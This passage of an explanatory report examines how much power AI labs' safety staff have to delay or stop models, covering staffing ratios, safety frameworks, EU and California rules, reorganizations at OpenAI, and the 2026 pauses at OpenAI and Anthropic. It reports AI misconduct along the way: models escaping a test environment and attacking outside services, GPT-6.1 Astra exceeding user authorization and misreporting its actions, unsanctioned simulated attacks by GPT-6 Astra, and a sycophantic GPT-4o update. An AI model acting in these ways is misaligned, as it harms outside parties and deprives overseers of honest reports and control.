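Labs also withhold some safety research. Shah and Farquhar write that most of their work on mitigations is unpublished, as are their team's recent experiments with debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can assess them. Publishing details of a safeguard can help people get around it. At most labs, safety probably still makes up a larger share of published research than of all research, because labs have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret and reputational reasons to publish safety research. Outsiders can't tell how large the difference is.

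### Do the ratios reveal priorities?

People who take the ratios seriously can argue that hiring is one of the few things a company can't fake cheaply. A lab can publish a safety policy in an afternoon, but employing a researcher costs these companies hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If a lab with billions of dollars in revenue employs only a few dozen people on a problem it describes as possibly catastrophic, outsiders may reasonably doubt that description or the lab's commitment.

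Some differences are also too large for different definitions of safety staff to explain. In the invented lab, the broadest count of safety staff was about four times the narrowest. OpenAI reportedly had around 200 safety staff and xAI two or three, a gap of about seventyfold. xAI would match OpenAI's 4.4% only if it had fewer than 70 employees in total, and in March 2026 it was advertising 27 jobs in data labeling alone. If Mentat's figures are even roughly right, xAI had put far less into safety staff than OpenAI.

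Publication counts also probably overstate safety's share of the labs' research. If labs publish safety research more readily than capabilities research, a 15% share in the open literature suggests that the true share is lower, which strengthens the case for worrying.

The share of a lab's staff who work on safety doesn't measure the resources they have. OpenAI's Superalignment team, with roughly 25 members, would have made up the same share of the company's staff whether it had received 20% of the company's computing power or none.

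The ratios can also fall when safety work improves. As DeepMind spread Frontier Safety across Google, fewer of the people doing it belonged to a team with safety in its name. When its researchers put a monitoring system into Gemini instead of writing a paper, the number of papers went down. An outsider relying on these counts could mistake either change for a retreat. Commercial hiring also lowers the share of safety staff, so a lab with a popular product will tend to look worse than one with no customers.

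The skeptics have the better argument about single percentages, and about rankings of labs whose figures are within a factor of three or four. This covers most of the comparisons people want to make, including OpenAI with Anthropic. A very large gap, like the one at xAI, is more informative, and so is a count of one team whose boundary stays the same from year to year. DeepMind's growth rates of 39% and 37% come from the best example of such a count, but Shah and colleagues did not report how fast the rest of the company grew, so the rates don't show whether safety's share of the staff went up or down.

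## 2025 and 2026: evidence about who can delay or stop a model

Evidence about who can delay or stop a model has to come from records other than the headcounts and paper counts that outsiders collect, because a lab could give its safety team a veto over releases without changing either. The most direct evidence is a lab's written rules on who approves a release. Reporting lines matter because a manager can usually overrule the people below, and control of computing power matters because nobody can test or monitor a large model without it. Sometimes there is also a known case in which a company changed its plans after people raised a safety objection.

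For each model, a lab decides whether to start training, whether to continue, whether its own staff may use the model, and whether to release it. Someone with a say in one of these decisions may have none in the others. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory models that it never intended to sell, so an outsider who counted it as a release that safety staff had blocked would be wrong on Anthropic's account.

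### Decision rights in the safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them, and describes who approves what. The labs revise these documents often, so the details depend on the version.

| Framework | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
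|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Staff who report on the model's abilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named, though the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision |
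| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable | An "appropriate" governance body | Nobody named |

At OpenAI, the preparedness team measures what a model can do, the advisory group turns the results into a recommendation, and the chief executive accepts or rejects it. The board can reverse the chief executive's decision. OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness is consistent with this process, since it didn't offer the power to make launch decisions.

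Anthropic's policy gave one safety post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a share in the decision to delay or stop a model. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, held the post in 2025. Someone with both jobs is hard for research managers to ignore, but also has a stake in the research going ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. Time magazine reported that the company had dropped its earlier pledge to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short.

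Google DeepMind's framework is the least specific of the three. The February 2025 version lists three councils, two at DeepMind and one at Google, as examples of bodies that might approve a plan. An outsider can't tell from it which council would handle a given model, or whether most of that council's members work on safety.

#### OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest written power to stop a release. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that OpenAI made it a board committee in September 2024, with the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. The committee had proposed the change after a 90-day review.

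This promise, made on a company blog and easy to withdraw, later gained some legal backing. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring if it met certain conditions. One was that the committee could require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.

The committee's members are directors, not the employees who test models, so a tester who thinks a model is unsafe has to hope the objection reaches them. Soon after the agreement, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the committee has ever used its formal power to do so.

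### What Europe and California require

Two sets of rules now call for labs to write down who is responsible for severe risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

The code's eighth safety commitment requires signatories to define who oversees severe risks, who manages them day to day, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks that it is effective. One way to meet the commitment is to give the monitoring job to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Signatories must also ensure that the people responsible have suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

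This is close to what outsiders have been trying to find out, but most of the answers go to the EU's AI Office rather than to the public. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial details. The AI Office may therefore know how much computing power a lab's safety staff can use, while journalists and researchers can only guess.

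California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, which must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure they follow it. They must also explain how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't require figures for safety staff, budgets or computing power, and a lab could meet the governance requirement with a paragraph naming a committee.

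In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law, separate from its own scaling policy. The safety frameworks in the table above already covered much of what the two sets of rules require, and they identify decision-makers. None of them states how many people or how much computing power go into safety work, a gap that OpenAI's disputed 20% promise had exposed in 2024.

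Two less noticed parts of SB 53 may help outsiders more than its better-known ones. The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and it protects employees who work on such risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Both parts make it somewhat riskier for a company to claim a safety decision it never made.

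### Two reorganizations at OpenAI

Two cases at OpenAI show that closing or moving a safety team is, by itself, weak evidence that safety has lost influence at a lab, though people often draw that conclusion.

In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's model behavior team, about 14 people, would join the much larger post-training team and report to its head. The group shaped the personality of OpenAI's models and worked on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that it was time to bring this work closer to core model development, and OpenAI confirmed the move. The team's founding leader started a new group within the company.

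An event five months earlier suggests why the move might have helped. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off, but that it went ahead because automated tests and user trials looked good. It admitted that this was the wrong decision and promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch.

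Those testers gave their opinion after the model was finished, when acting on it would have meant delaying a launch that the numbers supported. Weeks earlier, before there is a launch date, people inside post-training can change what the model is rewarded for. They also hear about a new training method when a colleague thinks of it. Some of this influence leaves no trace, because someone who fixes a problem during training never has to raise it as an objection.

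The same move can also weaken them. The head of post-training has to deliver a model that people like using, on time. When a team member finds a flaw just before launch, the person who decides how serious it is may also have to explain the delay. The manager of a separate safety department can take the dispute to the chief executive. After a merger, the dispute may end inside the team, and the manager who lost time over it reviews the performance of the person who raised it.

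Which effect is larger depends on details the press rarely gets, such as whether the 14 people kept their work, whether anyone outside post-training still had to approve the model's behavior, and whether the team could still get the computing power it needed for tests. Chen's memo gives the company's reason for the move but doesn't settle these questions.

#### Mission Alignment

In the second case, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, as Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer first reported. The team's name makes this case look worse. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes it as a team created to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and reports the closure alongside warnings from worried researchers. OpenAI called it a routine reorganization, according to TechCrunch. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's chief futurist, and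 the team's six members moved to other teams.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the team had approved releases or run tests on which releases depended. If it had done neither, closing it removed a group that could argue for the company's mission but could not stop a model. That may still be a loss, since a team of six with a senior leader can raise questions that nobody else is paid to raise. OpenAI's description of the change as "routine" is hard to check, and a company would probably use the word whether or not it was accurate. Testimony like Rosie Campbell's about the closing of the AGI Readiness team would help, but nobody has published anything comparable about these six people.

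Later in 2026, the remaining safety teams began reporting to a vice president for "research and safety". A joint post might make safety part of every research decision, or it might mean that one executive settles conflicts between research and safety before anyone more senior hears of them.

### OpenAI's pause and the model it withheld

Written rules and reporting lines describe how labs should make decisions. From August to November 2026, outsiders could also observe several decisions that slowed the labs down.

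| Decision | Company and date | Stated reason | Who announced or explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause some training for two weeks | OpenAI, August | To secure and monitor training after its models hacked outside systems | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, September | Poor results on alignment tests | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic, November | To reach a higher standard of security and alignment | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
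| Wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones | Anthropic, November | An experiment | Dario Amodei |

The August pause came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it ran smaller ones to gather what it called "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

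OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, not only at release, for models that reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach that level, and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra did. It still planned a broad release but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The safety rule seems to have changed the timing and form of the release, although OpenAI both wrote the rule and judged whether Astra had reached the threshold.

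The pause also produced a rare figure for safety resources. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. This is separate from the 20% OpenAI promised to alignment research in 2023. If the monitored work took 30 of every 100 units of the company's computing, the monitoring would take another six. Still, OpenAI was using scarce chips to monitor its own models, and it tied that use to particular training runs, which makes it harder to reclassify other work as safety.

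#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what a user had authorized and whether it honestly reported what it had done during a task.

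This is the closest public case to a safety objection that changed a decision. The results came from tests, and in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) traces the decision to concerns that the company's researchers had voiced. The decision was also commercially costly. OpenAI's developer conference was the next day, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, as Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

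A head of safety systems who explains a decision to reporters may have made it, recommended it, or only been told about it, so Jain's explanation doesn't show that Jain can block a release. OpenAI's framework assigns the decision to the chief executive. If the company followed it, Jain's staff supplied the evidence and Altman or a deputy accepted it, which would be real influence but not a veto. Outsiders would learn more from a case in which the safety staff objected, the chief executive wanted to release the model, and the company held it back.

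Jackson objects to OpenAI making the decision itself. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. So the standard that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 had allowed the release of a model that also had troubling results. OpenAI still planned to build later versions on GPT-6.1's base model, so it had not abandoned GPT-6.1 entirely.

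#### The objections nobody hears about

Outsiders may learn of a cancelled release from the news, but they usually don't hear about objections that management overruled. Suppose a safety team objects to ten launches and management cancels two of them. If only those two disputes become public, the team will seem to get its way every time, when its true success rate is 20%. OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update is valuable because it is one of the few public examples of an overruled objection, and OpenAI published it only because the launch had gone badly in public.

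Outsiders who count blocked launches can also underestimate a safety team's power. A team with a credible power to block releases may rarely use it, because product teams fix problems before asking for approval.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress regulate the pace of AI development. He also reported that Anthropic had voluntarily moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

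The essay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to accept some delay. They made the promise in public, with a date, at a newly listed company whose executives can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. The promise covers training as well as release, so a model with dangerous abilities would also arrive later inside the company. Constantin reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

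Amodei's announcement is much weaker evidence about the safety team. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reprints its central paragraph, which begins "We recently decided". Amodei doesn't say who "we" were. The alignment staff may have demanded the delay and got it, the security staff may have asked for it because they feared theft of the model's weights, or Amodei may have thought of it first and told both groups afterwards. The paragraph would read the same in each case.

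Anthropic delayed because it had decided to require a higher standard "than we had at that time", which suggests that it wasn't obeying an existing rule. In August, the company's position had been that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two positions don't strictly conflict, because the August one was about existing models and the later one was about the next generation. But leaders who chose to raise the standard in November could later choose to lower it, unless somebody else had to agree.

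#### Was it a real delay?

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay could be safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another reader answered that using the announcement as a cover would be egregious and that somebody would blow the whistle. That argument is reasonable, and California's protections for employees strengthen it a little, but it works better against an outright lie than against a true but incomplete explanation. If the schedule had slipped by three weeks for ordinary reasons and by three more for safety, no employee would have much to report.

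Six days before Amodei's essay, an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned a delay in pretraining, to allow for more security, in a reply to Axios. This was presumably the same delay, which makes it less likely that Amodei invented it, although both statements came from the company.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Six weeks is short by comparison, and a safety team could have won that delay without much power.

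#### The staff transfers

In the months before the essay, Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, describes these as engineers joining the "safety team", but some will be protecting model weights from theft, and a narrow count of safety researchers would leave them out.

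A hundred people are about 2% of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had in September, but more than twice the 40 safety staff that one outside analyst had estimated a year earlier. The transfers show that Anthropic's leaders could redirect a large group quickly, and senior people may bring influence with them when they move. Leaders can also move the group back a few months later, and the safety team may have no say in either decision.

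On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Deutscher reports that they also described taking a similar step with OpenAI's next flagship model. Because the two competitors announced slowdowns within hours of each other, the announcements are better evidence of what their chief executives were prepared to do that week than of the standing of either company's safety staff.

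### Anonymous staff, departing staff and company statements

The week before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

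That is a lot of sources for a news story, so the doubts are unlikely to be one faction's invention. But the two companies had roughly 9,800 employees between them, so two dozen people would be about 0.25% even if all of them worked there, and some of Mills's sources were outside the companies. Worried people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the researchers or most of them.

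Mills's article contains some indirect evidence about authority. Employees told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. People who could block a release themselves would have less reason to fear this. But Axios protected its sources by not describing their jobs, so readers can't tell whether any of them worked on safety or were in roles such as sales, where nobody would expect them to have a veto.

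In response, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither company disputed that staff had these doubts, which mildly supports the story, but neither identified who would decide to hold back.

#### People who put their names to it

Named sources are easier to judge. Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everybody by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

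Departing employees may want to justify leaving, and they know only the part of the company they worked in. But unlike most critics, they have given up a salary. Coxon's most informative statement to the press may be that he did not believe Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety, as eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports. This went against the general direction of the story, and someone who only wanted to damage the company would hardly have volunteered it. He worried that competition could push even a careful company into accepting larger risks later.

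Hubinger's statement, by contrast, is unusual because he stayed and criticized the situation under his own name and title. That suggests Anthropic's safety leaders could speak freely in public, a right that former OpenAI staff said they had lacked in 2024. It doesn't show that they had the power to decide, since a company sure of its course might tolerate criticism that has little effect on its plans. Fortune (2026) quotes another researcher's view that the more senior an employee is, the more worried they are. If that's true, worry among senior staff had not been enough to stop either company from building more powerful models.

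#### Statements from the companies

A lab's statements are the best source for what it did, because it knows its own decisions better than anyone, but they are usually a poor source for why. Companies also chose how and when to release much of what outsiders know about these decisions. OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing Astra before telling anyone else. The GPT-6.1 story is somewhat more convincing because the Wall Street Journal reported it first and OpenAI had to respond, although newspapers sometimes get such stories from the company too.

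Both companies were preparing to sell shares in the second half of 2026, and had to persuade investors that they were growing and governments that they were safe. A pause can serve either purpose. After OpenAI's August announcement, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai collected reactions from people who suspected that the pause was marketing, or a new excuse for training runs that had gone badly. They pointed out that outsiders can hardly tell either from a genuine pause. The same article also gives a reason to take the pause more seriously, which is that slowing down on purpose was expensive when investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's revenue. Revenue had grown by 18% in a quarter, while the operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

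ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay. This was eleven days after a record share offering, and one day's trading can't show what caused the rise. But the rise undermines the assumption that announcing a delay must hurt a company, which many people rely on when they treat such announcements as sincere.

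Amodei's essay mentions an arrangement that could eventually produce better evidence. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. An evaluator could read the messages from before the delay and find out how long a delay the safety staff had asked for, if any.
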